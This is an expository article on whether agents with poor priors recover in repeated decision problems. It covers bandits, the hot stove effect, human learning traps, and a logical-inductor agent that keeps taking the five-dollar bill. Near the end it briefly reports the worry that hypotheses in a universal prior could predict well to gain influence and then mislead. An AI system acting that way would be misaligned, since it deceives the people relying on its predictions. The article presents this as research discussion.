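# Learning under bad priors: whether agents with poor early beliefs recover in decision problems

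## Learning from one's own choices: the problem and the basic terms

Learning under bad priors is a topic in decision theory and in the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agents in question start with poor beliefs about what their actions do and can learn only from the results of the actions they take. Evidence may correct such an agent's beliefs so that it ends up acting well, but the agent may also stay wrong forever if a poor belief keeps it from trying the one action that would expose the mistake. Researchers have studied the question for Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to a list of possible environments; for agents whose beliefs come from logical induction, a method in which a market of trading programs sets the probabilities; and for markets whose participants bid for the right to choose the action.

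The usual setting is a repeated decision problem. In each of many rounds, the agent picks one action from a fixed list and then sees an outcome. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the agent considers it (usually called "reward" in reinforcement learning). The agent's starting beliefs are its prior, and updating means revising its beliefs based on what it sees. A Bayesian agent updates by multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the outcome, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

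### Forecasters and agents

A meteorologist who gives rain a 10% chance finds out the next day whether it rained, as she would have if she had said 90%. Her forecasts don't affect the evidence she gets, so a bad prior does little harm.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on agents that face environments of almost any kind, collects the main theorems on how easily a forecaster can recover from a poor prior. One is Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem that if a forecaster's prior rules out nothing that can happen, then with probability one her beliefs about the rest of the sequence converge to the true probabilities, even on questions about the whole infinite future.

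When a sequence contains no randomness, it is easy to limit how many mistakes a bad prior can cause. Suppose a fixed rule generates a string of zeros and ones, and the forecaster's prior gives that rule a weight of one in a thousand. On each round she predicts the symbol she thinks more likely. Whenever she is wrong, she had given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability she assigned to the true string falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below one in a thousand, because the true rule alone contributes that much. Ten halvings would take it below that level, so she makes at most nine mistakes, however long the string. With a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is nineteen.

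These guarantees hold only if the truth is among the forecaster's hypotheses. If she gives it a probability of exactly zero, she will never come to believe it, whatever she sees. No forecaster can predict every sequence well, because for each forecaster there is a sequence that always continues with the symbol she thinks less likely. If she gives the truth some positive probability, the prior mainly affects how many mistakes she makes at the start.

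Unlike a forecaster, an agent sees only the result of the action it took and learns nothing directly about the others. Part of the forecaster's guarantee still holds. Leike shows that if a Bayesian agent follows some policy (a rule for choosing an action based on everything seen so far), and the true environment is among its hypotheses, then the utility it expects from that policy converges to the utility the policy actually yields. The result covers only the policy the agent follows. Another policy might do far better in the true environment, but if the agent expects that policy to do worse, it does not follow it and so gets no evidence that this expectation is wrong.

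*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same loop. The agent concludes that an action is bad and does not take it, so it may not get the feedback that would have corrected its reasoning.

The choice of prior also matters more for an agent that acts than for one that only forecasts. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable way the data could arise. For a forecaster of computable sequences, swapping one universal prior for another changes the bound on her mistakes by a constant. Leike argues that no such result is possible for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to plan its actions. A bad choice of prior can do drastic harm to AIXI's decisions.

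### Exploration, looking ahead, and traps

An agent exploits when it takes the action that currently looks best, and explores when it takes a different one, either to learn something or because a rule requires it. When it explores, it gives up the utility it could have had on that round.

Whether it seems worthwhile to give up immediate reward for information depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A myopic agent picks the option it expects to give the most reward in the current round. A forward-looking agent also considers later rounds, including how it could then use the information it gains now.

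Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers each round. The left lever always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this. The right lever either always pays 0 or always pays 1. It actually pays 1, but the agent thinks the chance of that is only 10%. A myopic agent therefore values the right lever at 0.1, pulls the left one every round, and never learns that the right one pays more.

A forward-looking agent can see that one pull of the right lever would reveal whether that lever is better. The trial lowers its expected payoff by 0.4 on that round but gives it a 10% chance of an extra 0.5 on every later round, an expected gain of 0.05 per round. The trial is therefore worth making if at least ten rounds remain, including the trial itself.

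Looking ahead helps, but how much depends on the prior. If the agent had given the good payout a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would need a thousand rounds left before trying the right lever looked worthwhile. Many forward-looking agents also discount the future, multiplying utility k rounds away by γ^k for some γ below 1. The total value of all future rounds is then finite, so for any such γ, a sufficiently pessimistic prior will keep the agent from ever trying the right lever.

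In the lever problem, a bad trial wastes at most one round. Other problems contain traps, which are actions or states that cause a loss the agent can never recover. Leike takes an example from Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI: one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent does not know which is which. Whichever it picks, there is a possible environment in which it loses a full unit of reward on every round from then on, and it learns this too late to use the knowledge. Video games, which are often used to test learning agents, hide this difficulty because an agent that loses can start again, unlike a robot that drives off a cliff.

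### Three senses of recovery

Claims that an agent "learns" or "recovers" despite a bad prior can mean quite different things, which are easy to confuse.

- Accuracy on taken actions: the agent's expectations about the actions it actually takes approach the truth.
- Accuracy on all actions: its expectations approach the truth for every available action, including those it never takes.
- Best action in the limit: the share of rounds on which it takes anything other than the best available action shrinks to zero. This is what "recover" means below, unless something else is specified.

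The myopic agent at the two levers has accuracy on taken actions but neither of the others. It expects 0.5 from the left lever and gets 0.5 every time, so its predictions about the lever it pulls are always correct. But it still values the right lever at 0.1 when the true value is 1, so it earns 0.5 less each round than it could. Because it never pulls the right lever, it gets no evidence of this error.

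An agent can also take the best action without having accurate beliefs about every action. If the right lever actually paid 0, the same agent would be taking the best action on every round, but its belief about the right lever would always be slightly wrong. Conversely, the knowledge-seeking agents Leike describes learn the value of actions they don't take, but they have no reason to settle on the most rewarding one, because they ignore reward and act only to gain information.

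An agent that mostly exploits therefore doesn't need to be right about everything. What it can't afford is to underrate the best action so badly that something worse looks better. Overrating is much less dangerous: the agent takes the overrated action, the results disappoint, and the belief comes down. An underrated action may never get its chance. (Traps spoil this comfortable asymmetry, since an agent that overrates a trap finds out too late.)

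An agent can meet the "shrinks to zero" condition and still make mistakes forever. Leike considers an agent with two levers, one worth 0 on average and the other worth 1, that pulls the bad lever on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million rounds it has made only twenty mistakes, and by the definition above it has recovered. It fails a stricter standard called asymptotic optimality, under which the utility the agent can expect from each point onward must converge to the best attainable from that point. With a fixed discount rate, every bad pull loses a fixed fraction of the discounted future utility, so the agent's expected utility keeps falling short of the best attainable.

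Once an agent has fallen into a trap where every action yields no utility, anything it does counts as the best available action, because all its actions are equally good. In problems with traps, one also has to look at regret, which is the total utility the agent has forgone compared with following the best policy from the start.

### The five-and-ten problem

Much of the argument about untaken actions uses one example, in which an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. In the repeated version, the agent faces this choice every round, and its utility for the round is the number of dollars it took. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, posed the problem in this form for agents that get their beliefs from logical induction.

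It would be striking if a serious theory of choice failed on this problem, because the usual reasons for failure are absent. The problem involves no chance and no opponent, each action affects only its own round, and the rule that turns actions into utility is very simple. If an agent with plenty of computing power and endless practice keeps taking the 5, the fault must lie in how it evaluates the action it doesn't take.

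People easily choose ten dollars over five, even when they think oddly about the alternative. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the ten and asks herself what would happen if she took the five. Her answer might be absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!" She still takes the ten, because five dollars still looks like the worse option. Equally absurd expectations about taking the ten would be a serious problem for an agent, and some logical inductors have them.

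Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show a gap in the theory of what an action's consequences are, in a case where everything else is known. They don't expect intelligent machines to make bad choices about banknotes.

### Evidential and causal choice

To evaluate an action an agent needs some way to attach an expected utility to it, and there are two main proposals.

Evidential choice ranks actions by conditional expectation, the utility an agent expects on learning that it takes a given action. The standard formula, given in a problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare, multiplies the value of taking the action in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state given that one takes the action, then adds up the results.

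An agent that uses causal choice ranks actions by what they would cause. It assigns the same probability under every option to anything its action cannot influence, such as a fact already settled.

The two usually agree, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record has set out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes.

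Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent should expect $990,000 if it learns that it takes only the opaque box, and $11,000 if it learns that it takes both. Evidential choice therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal choice recommends taking both, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls this guaranteed extra $1,000 the simplest argument for taking both.

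Conditional expectations can be a problem for learning because, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out, they are undefined for any action the agent is certain not to take. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain not to take the action, this is zero divided by zero.

A little uncertainty about its own choice gives every action a nonzero probability, but the agent's expectations can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always goes left. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects disaster conditional on going right. This expectation is well defined and may be accurate for damaged agents, but it is no guide to what would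 happen if an undamaged agent went right. If the agent goes left only because of this reasoning, it is making a mistake that it will not discover by always going left.

Switching to causal choice doesn't supply the missing information. A causal chooser needs a counterfactual expectation for each action, which is the utility it thinks the action would bring if taken. If it has never taken an action, it has no results to check that expectation against. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with accurate beliefs takes the 10 under either of the two rules. An agent that follows either rule and takes the 5 does so because of what it believes about the 10.

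## How early bad luck becomes permanent in a simple repeated choice

In the lever problem, the agent started out wrong about the better lever. When payoffs are random, an agent with a reasonable prior can also become wrong about it after a few unlucky results.

Researchers usually study this in a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options called "arms". Each arm's payouts vary randomly around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. A greedy agent, like the myopic agent at the levers, always picks the arm it currently estimates to have the highest average.

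### A worked example

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that each give a reward of 1 or 0. Option A gives 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. Option B gives 1 with probability 0.8, but the agent has to learn B's success rate by trying it. Each round, the agent picks the option with the higher estimated success rate, and it picks B if they tie.

The agent's prior about B is a Beta(a, b) distribution. The agent estimates B's success rate as if it had already seen a successes and b failures, so its first estimate is a/(a + b). Each new success adds one to a, and each new failure adds one to b. A Beta(1, 1) prior treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

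With a Beta(1,1) prior, the agent's estimate for B after s successes and f failures is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). This is at least 0.5 exactly when s is at least f, so the agent stays with B until the failures first outnumber the successes, and then switches to A. A's results carry no information about B, so the estimate for B never changes again and the agent never returns to B.

The chance of this follows from the gambler's-ruin formula, which gives the probability that a gambler with favourable odds still goes broke at some point. Let h be the chance that the failures ever gain one on the successes, counting from now. The next result is a failure with probability 0.2, and then it has already happened. With probability 0.8 the next result is a success, and the failures must then gain two, one after the other, which has probability h × h. So

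h = 0.2 + 0.8h².

The solutions are 1 and 0.25. B succeeds more often than it fails, so its successes tend to outnumber its failures by a growing margin, and the failures may never catch up. The correct solution is therefore 0.25, which equals 0.2/0.8. One agent in four gives up the better option forever and then earns 0.3 less per round.

Most of this risk comes from the first try. B fails on it 20% of the time, which accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points. That failure leaves the agent with an estimate of 1/3 for an option whose true value is 0.8. Another 3.2 points come from one success followed by two failures. Once an agent has seen five more successes than failures, its chance of ever abandoning B is 1 in 4,096.

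An agent with a Beta(3,1) prior starts with an estimate of 0.75 and gives up on B only when failures outnumber successes by three. The chance that failures ever gain one on successes is 1/4, and this must happen three times, so the probability of giving up is (1/4)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. An agent with a Beta(1,3) prior starts at 0.25 and never tries B.

The chance of failure here depends on which way the prior leans. An agent with a Beta(10,10) prior is much more confident than one with a Beta(1,1) prior, but it still abandons B as soon as failures outnumber successes, so its chance of failure is also 25%.

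The same calculation works for other success rates. If B succeeds with probability p ≥ 0.5, an agent with a Beta(1,1) prior abandons it with probability (1 − p)/p. With a Beta(3,1) prior, the probability is ((1 − p)/p)³.

| B's true success rate | Abandons B, Beta(1,1) | Abandons B, Beta(3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.1% |

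If B is exactly as good as A, the agent is certain to end up thinking B is worse. After a run of good luck with B, the agent keeps trying it and corrects its estimate, but after a run of bad luck it stops trying B and the low estimate remains. Jerker Denrell and James March named this bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

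### The price of optimism

An optimistic prior protects the agent when B is good but reduces its utility when B is bad. Suppose B succeeds only 40% of the time. The agent is certain to give it up eventually, after five tries on average with a Beta(1,1) prior and fifteen with Beta(3,1). Each try loses 0.1 units of utility in expectation, so the extra optimism loses one unit in total. This loss is small compared with the benefit when B is good, because the optimistic agent avoids losing 0.3 on every later round in most of the cases where the Beta(1,1) agent would have got stuck.

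Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, analyse this trade-off for greedy agents with any number of initially unknown arms. Their agent scores each arm by (successes + α)/(pulls + β), as if it had already seen α successes in β pulls. The main results require the agent's initial estimate for each arm, α/β, to be at least as high as the best arm's true success rate.

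Such an agent eventually settles on one arm for good. Each arm has a lowest score that it would ever reach if it were pulled forever, and Zhou and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the agent settles on the arm whose lowest score is highest. The agent can therefore abandon the best arm because of a single early dip in its score, even if that arm's average is far better. Adding imaginary successes makes the agent more optimistic and these dips shallower. As the optimism increases, the chance of settling on a worse arm falls exponentially, while the reward lost to testing bad arms grows only in proportion to the optimism.

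For any fixed α and β, however, the chance of getting stuck stays above zero, so average regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The growth is slow enough to look flat in the paper's simulations of 5,000 rounds. The paper argues that an agent with a limited number of rounds should accept a small risk of getting stuck, because the continued exploration needed to remove it would add more regret than it prevents. This is sensible advice for a clinical trial with a fixed end date, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover.

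### How often myopic Bayesian agents fail

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that failure is much more general than the worked example, which has convenient numbers and one known option. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between two products. Each customer sees all earlier results but ignores the value of information to later customers, so together they behave like one myopic agent. They begin with N₀ free samples of each product.

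The paper finds that if the two products are close in quality, the probability that customers who go by the plain averages never choose the better one is at least some constant times 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the number of free samples therefore only halves this lower bound on the chance of failure. Such failures are much more common than the obvious case, in which every free sample of the better product is bad, because that case becomes exponentially unlikely as N₀ grows.

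For customers with Beta(a, b) priors, belief strength M is the sum a + b, or the larger sum if the two products have different priors. Beta(1,1) has strength 2 and Beta(3,1) has strength 4. A prior of strength M is like a flat prior updated on M − 2 imaginary observations.

The theorem on belief strength limits how far such a prior can pull a customer's estimate from the observed average. After n samples, the estimate stays within √(η/n) of the average, where η is at most a constant times M/√N₀. A second theorem shows that if the products are close in quality, any customers whose estimates stay that close to the averages have a guaranteed positive chance of failure, which shrinks exponentially in η. This guaranteed chance is therefore smaller when beliefs are stronger and larger when there are more real samples to outweigh them.

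Strong beliefs do not necessarily protect an agent, because M measures only how much imaginary evidence the prior contains, not whether that evidence is favourable. Beta(3,1) and Beta(1,3) both have strength 4, but in the worked example, where the agent has no free samples, an agent with the Beta(3,1) prior fails 1.6% of the time and one with the Beta(1,3) prior always fails. A minimum failure rate that holds for both optimists and pessimists must be low when beliefs are strong, because strong optimists rarely fail.

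Customers can fail to try the better product even when their prior is correct. Suppose the quality of both products is drawn from exactly the distribution the customers believe in, with an expected payoff of 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 0.1, nobody ever tries the second product. The first product's expected advantage starts at 0.1. New results move it up or down, but its average over all possible results stays at 0.1. Customers switch only when the advantage has fallen to zero or below, so the cases where they never switch must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. Since the advantage can't exceed 1, those cases must have a total probability of at least 0.1. In some of them the second product is the better one, unless the prior rules that out.

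Optimism helps in this model too. If customers add a bonus of √(η/n) to each average, their chance of failure falls exponentially as η grows, and a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds makes average regret per round shrink to zero. Only a small share of customers need to be optimists, because the rest can see the optimists' results. Pessimistic customers, whether mildly or severely so, have much the same guaranteed minimum chance of failure as customers who go by plain averages.

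### Planning ahead

An agent that values later rounds has a reason to try B again after a failure. In the worked example with a Beta(1,1) prior and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent's estimate for B after one failure is 1/3, so trying B again gives up 1/6 in expected reward compared with A. But there is a 1/3 chance of a success, which would bring the estimate back to 0.5. One more success would raise it to 0.6, and B would then look better than A by 0.1 on every later round. This possibility is worth about 1.6, far more than the 1/6 given up, so the agent does not stop at the first failure, which caused most of the myopic agent's trouble.

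After four failures in a row, the agent stops trying B. Its estimate of B's success rate is then 1/6, so another try would lower its expected immediate reward by 1/3. It sees only a 3% chance that B is better than A. Even if one more try revealed B's exact success rate, the agent would expect to gain only about 0.26 from knowing it. So it chooses A, which teaches it nothing about B, and it never switches back. The probability of four failures in a row is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, and other unlucky sequences add to the chance of abandoning B. A more patient agent tries B for longer, but for any γ below 1, enough early failures will make it stop.

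The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop choosing between two prices, without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each, may settle on the less profitable one for good. This can happen even if the shop follows the best possible plan for its discounted profits. This failure is called incomplete learning, which means that with positive probability the agent takes the best action only finitely many times. Banihashem and colleagues list later proofs of failure for sellers who can choose from a range of prices and for similar control problems. Those proofs concern greedy choice and show only that the chance of failure is positive.

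*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies users who each control a fixed number of rounds, m, in a row. Each user has seen everything earlier users saw and plans perfectly over their own m rounds. Each use of an arm has a small cost, and users may skip a round. For every fixed m and every choice of Beta priors that makes one arm look better at first, there is a positive probability that users try the truly better arm a few times and then give up on it.

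The proof depends on an arm's record becoming so bad that even m − 1 successes in a row would not make it look better than the other arm. A user then has no reason to try it, because no result could change her choice in time for her to benefit. In the worked example, an agent that looks m rounds ahead reaches this point after at most m initial failures, so it fails with probability at least 0.2^m. The general lower bound also shrinks exponentially with m, and the paper leaves open how quickly the true probability of failure falls.

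An exception occurs when users care only about their best result, can't skip rounds, and break ties at random. A user who succeeds in her first round has nothing left to gain, so she picks at random in the remaining rounds. These random choices provide enough exploration for later users to learn which arm is better.

As in the two-lever example, a pessimistic enough prior can also keep a planner from trying a new policy even once, for instance if the planner predicts that any change will lead to disaster.

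### When greedy choice corrects itself

In the worked example, taking A teaches the agent nothing about B. If the agent knows that the options are related, it may learn from the results of one that it was wrong about the other. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when this is enough for a greedy agent to recover. Their agent has a finite list of possible worlds, including the true one, and each world specifies the average payoff of every option. Each round, the agent finds the world that best fits its data and takes that world's best option.

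Whether an agent recovers from bad early luck depends on whether the worlds it considers possible include a decoy. A decoy is a false world whose best option pays the same as it does in the true world, where another option pays more. Suppose A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.8 in the true world, but the agent believes in a false world where A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.3. It takes A, gets the 0.5 it expected, and never finds out that it is wrong. If A paid 0.6 in the false world, the agent would still take A at first, but it would get 0.5 where it expected 0.6, and after enough rounds it would drop the false world.

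Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, the greedy agent recovers from any initial data, and its regret grows only logarithmically. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each option, it has a positive, possibly very small, chance of taking the decoy's best option forever.

The paper finds decoys in almost all problems in which payoffs are a linear, polynomial or merely smooth function of the option chosen. Problems without decoys are easy enough that almost any sensible method succeeds, including any that stops choosing an option once that option is known to be inferior.

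Greedy choice can do better when the agent sees relevant information before each choice, such as a patient's age and symptoms. It succeeds if payoffs depend linearly on this information and the information varies enough. The option that looks best then changes from case to case, so the agent gathers varied evidence without trying to explore.

### Learning traps in people

People also form false beliefs that keep them from seeing contrary evidence, and bad luck is not the only cause. The psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis showed this in 2018 with a task that Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) describe in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* Participants saw a series of objects, such as insects with different markings, and chose whether to approach or avoid each one. They gained or lost money when they approached an object, but learned nothing about it when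 they avoided it. An object was bad only if it had both of two particular features.

Only about 20% of participants found the two-feature rule. About 45% settled on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding every insect with spots. Following such a rule meant avoiding every bad object but also many good ones. These participants never lost money, so they saw no sign of a mistake, and most were convinced they had mastered the task. The cause here is overgeneralisation. Objects with the same features always gave the same result, but participants drew too broad a conclusion from the bad ones.

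Budiono and colleagues repeated the task with 16 cartoon bees, four of them dangerous. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point and approaching a dangerous one lost five. A participant who follows a one-feature rule avoids four of the twelve friendly bees. If all the bees appear equally often, that participant misses out on 16 points over a learning phase of 64 trials, so learning that the rule is too broad would be worth a sting or two. But a participant who is sure that every spotted bee stings expects to lose five points by approaching one and learn nothing.

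In each of the second and third experiments, 19 trapped participants went through a second learning phase alone, and none found the two-feature rule.

Other trapped participants could see a partner's choices during the second phase, but not the results. In the first experiment the partners were people, and only seven trapped participants had a partner who knew the two-feature rule. One of the seven escaped, but the group was too small to draw a conclusion. The second experiment used computer programs as partners. Among the 25 trapped participants who watched a program that followed the two-feature rule, about a third escaped. Fewer than 10% escaped among the 24 who watched a program that followed the opposite one-feature rule, even though that program also approached bees they were wrongly avoiding.

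In the third experiment, participants also read a description of their partner's rule. Of the 25 with a two-feature partner, 80% escaped, as did over 30% of the 32 whose partner used only the other feature. Much of the earlier difficulty therefore came from having to work out the partner's rule from the partner's choices alone. The paper suggests that participants may also have dismissed a one-feature partner as incompetent, since that partner avoided bees they knew to be friendly. More than 15% of the participants with a one-feature partner copied the partner's rule, replacing one entrenched belief with another, even though they had by then seen enough to find the right rule.

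## How a false belief about an untaken action survives in the market

The greedy agents in the bandit examples went wrong through bad luck. An agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor can stay wrong about the better action even when luck is not involved, and extra computing power does not help.

### The market and the agent

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what a long-running program will output. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price can serve as a probability. Each day a theorem prover proves some new facts, and traders, which are programs that must run reasonably fast, use the prices to decide what to buy and sell.

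The abridged version of *Logical Induction* defines a logical inductor as any sequence of prices against which no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. Many different sequences qualify. The original algorithm produces one from a list of all possible traders, bringing in more of them each day and giving those earlier in the list more money to bet with. According to the essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, all but finitely many traders have negligible wealth. The list can be in any order, and the order chosen determines whose opinions dominate the prices at first, so it is the market's equivalent of a prior.

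An agent can consult such a market about its own choices because its choice is the output of a program, which is a mathematical fact like any other. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent's output on round n is Aₙ, which is either 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10. Taking the 5 is therefore worth 0.5 and taking the 10 is worth 1. The agent looks up two conditional expectations in that day's prices and follows this rule:

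Take the 5 if E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10). Otherwise take the 10.

The rule is circular, since the prices concern a choice that depends on the prices. The market avoids the classic paradoxes of self-reference because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Garrabrant showed that for some logical inductors this agent ends up taking the 5, although one would hope that it always eventually took the 10.

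### How a conditional contract works

The proof uses conditional contracts, which are bets on an outcome given an action. Sam Eisenstat notes in a reply to Garrabrant that a trader can build them from ordinary bets.

Let A be the action, O the outcome, P(A) the market's probability of A, and p its probability of O given A. By the definition of conditional probability, a share of "A and O" costs p × P(A). A trader who wants the conditional contract buys one such share and p shares of "not A", which together cost p × (1 − P(A)). The total cost is p, regardless of the price of A.

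| What happens | The share of "A and O" pays | The p shares of "not A" pay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes A and O follows | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| The agent takes A and O does not follow | 0 | 0 | −p |
| The agent does not take A | 0 | p | 0 |

Suppose "A" costs 4 cents and "A and O" costs 1 cent, so p is 0.25. The trader pays 1 cent for a share of "A and O" and 24 cents for a quarter of a share of "not A". If the agent does not take A, the quarter share pays 25 cents and the trader gets its money back. A trader that sells the contract has the opposite gains and losses, so it also breaks even in that case.

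The same method works for utility. The trader replaces the share of "A and O" with one that pays the agent's utility if the agent takes A, and p becomes the conditional expectation of utility.

### The wealthy trader

In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It spends all of it on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of taking the 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking the 10 at about 0. The other traders have too little money to move either number much, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the 5, because they were accurate, and it gets its stake back on the 10, because the agent didn't take it. It starts the next round as rich as before and makes the same bets again.

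The other traders can't grow rich enough to overturn these prices later. The algorithm sets prices so that all the traders together can gain only a limited amount, and the wealthy trader never loses anything to the rest.

This assumes that the theorem prover works out Aₙ and Uₙ before the next round. If it takes longer, the trader's money is still tied up when the next choice comes, so the trader can bet only on rounds far enough apart for each bet to settle before it places the next one. The agent still takes the 5 on all of those rounds, so it never switches to the 10 for good.

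Suppose, for simplicity, that the traders in a small market bet directly against each other and have $1,000 between them. A pessimist has $990 and bets that the 10 is worthless. Some optimists have the other $10 and bet, correctly, that the 10 is worth 1. Everyone agrees that the 5 is worth 0.5. Each round, each side stakes 7% of its wealth on contracts about the 10. The two sides' stakes match only if the price of a contract equals the optimists' share of the total wealth, which is 0.01 at the start. The optimists therefore spend 70 cents on 70 contracts, and the pessimist puts up the remaining $69.30 of the possible $70 payout.

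If the agent never takes the 10, both sides get their stakes back every time. After 1,000 rounds, the pessimist has sold 70,000 contracts on a false belief and still has exactly $990, and the price is still 0.01.

Now suppose something forces the agent to take the 10 on every hundredth round. Each time, the pessimist loses 7% of its wealth to the optimists.

| After round | Times the agent has taken the 10 | Pessimist's wealth | Expected utility of the 10 |
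|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $990 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | $921 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 2 | $856 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5 | $689 | 0.31 |
| 900 | 9 | $515 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $479 | 0.52 |

On round 1,001 the 10 looks better than the 5, and the agent takes it without being forced. The pessimist then loses 7% of its wealth every round, and after a hundred more rounds it has about 34 cents. Of the first 1,000 rounds, only the ten on which the agent took the 10 changed anyone's wealth. Garrabrant's trader is more exposed than this pessimist because it bets everything, so one or two observations of the 10 could end its control of the price.

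### Why the guarantees of logical induction still hold

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood in logical statements. This does not rule out a permanent mistake about something as simple as the value of a banknote.

But the market's prices for the relevant sentences are all correct in the limit. The agent takes the 5 every time, so "Aₙ = 10" and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" are both false, and their prices fall towards 0. The conditional expectation depends on the ratio of these two prices, and two numbers close to zero can have almost any ratio. Suppose "Aₙ = 10" is priced at 0.001. If "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" is priced at 0.00001, the market's probability of the full payoff, given that the agent takes the 10, is 1%. If it is priced at 0.00099, the probability is 99%. Both prices are within 0.001 of the correct value, 0, in either case,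 but the agent takes the 5 in the first case and the 10 in the second.

Traders also cannot exploit the market's false belief. A trader that knows the 10 is worth 1 can buy contracts on it for a penny each on every round, but the pennies are always refunded because the agent never takes the 10, so the trader never makes a profit. More computing time or better-informed traders would not correct the belief, because there would still be no bet on the 10 that anyone could win.

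The agent has accuracy on taken actions but not accuracy on all actions. This mistake doesn't follow from the theory. If the richest trader had valued the 10 correctly, the same agent would have taken it from the start, and the market would have been just as good a logical inductor.

### What stronger links to proof can repair

The agent in this problem can find out what the 10 is worth without taking it. The agent's utility, Uₙ, is defined as Aₙ/10, so "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" has a very short proof.

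Eisenstat points out that the market would handle this problem correctly if it gave probability 1 to everything the theorem prover has already proved and its prices obeyed the rules of propositional logic on every round. Once the prover has proved "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1", the market would have to give probability 0 to "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1". All the probability it gives to taking the 10 would then be on the case where the utility is 1. As long as that probability is above zero, the expected utility of taking the 10 is exactly 1, and no amount of betting can change it.

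The strictness matters because an ordinary logical inductor becomes confident of provable statements only gradually. Suppose it gives "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" a probability of 0.999. That leaves a probability of 0.001 that the agent takes the 10 and gets something else. If the market gives taking the 10 a probability of only 0.001, this error is large enough to make the 10 look worthless.

Eisenstat says the five-and-ten problem is an illustration, and he does not offer this repair as a general solution. The cases of real interest, he says, are those in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Suppose the payoffs came from a machine that the agent can't take apart, or from a program too slow to run in time. No proof would then hold the price in place. "The 10 pays 1" would be a guess about a pattern, and an agent that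 has always taken the 5 has never seen an instance of that pattern. Traders that bet for or against the guess would all get their money back. The repair therefore works only when the agent could have worked out the payoff without trying the action, and a poor prior does the most damage when it can't.

### Whether one dominant trader is a fair picture

A commenter, William_S, asked Garrabrant whether the wealthy trader represents the basic difficulty or is just one way for the agent to fail. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to assume the worst, such as a rich, hostile trader. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he calls this a difficult question. He expects this partly because of the "malignancy" of the universal prior, the worry that some hypotheses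 in such a prior would predict well to gain influence and then use it to mislead.

The failure requires much less than a single trader with 99% of the wealth and exactly the wrong opinion about the 10, which would be quite a coincidence. In the small market above, only the total wealth on each side matters, so a hundred pessimists with $9.90 each would have the same effect as one with $990. The agent takes the 5 whenever the expected utility of the 10 is below 0.5, so even pessimists with a total of $501 are enough.

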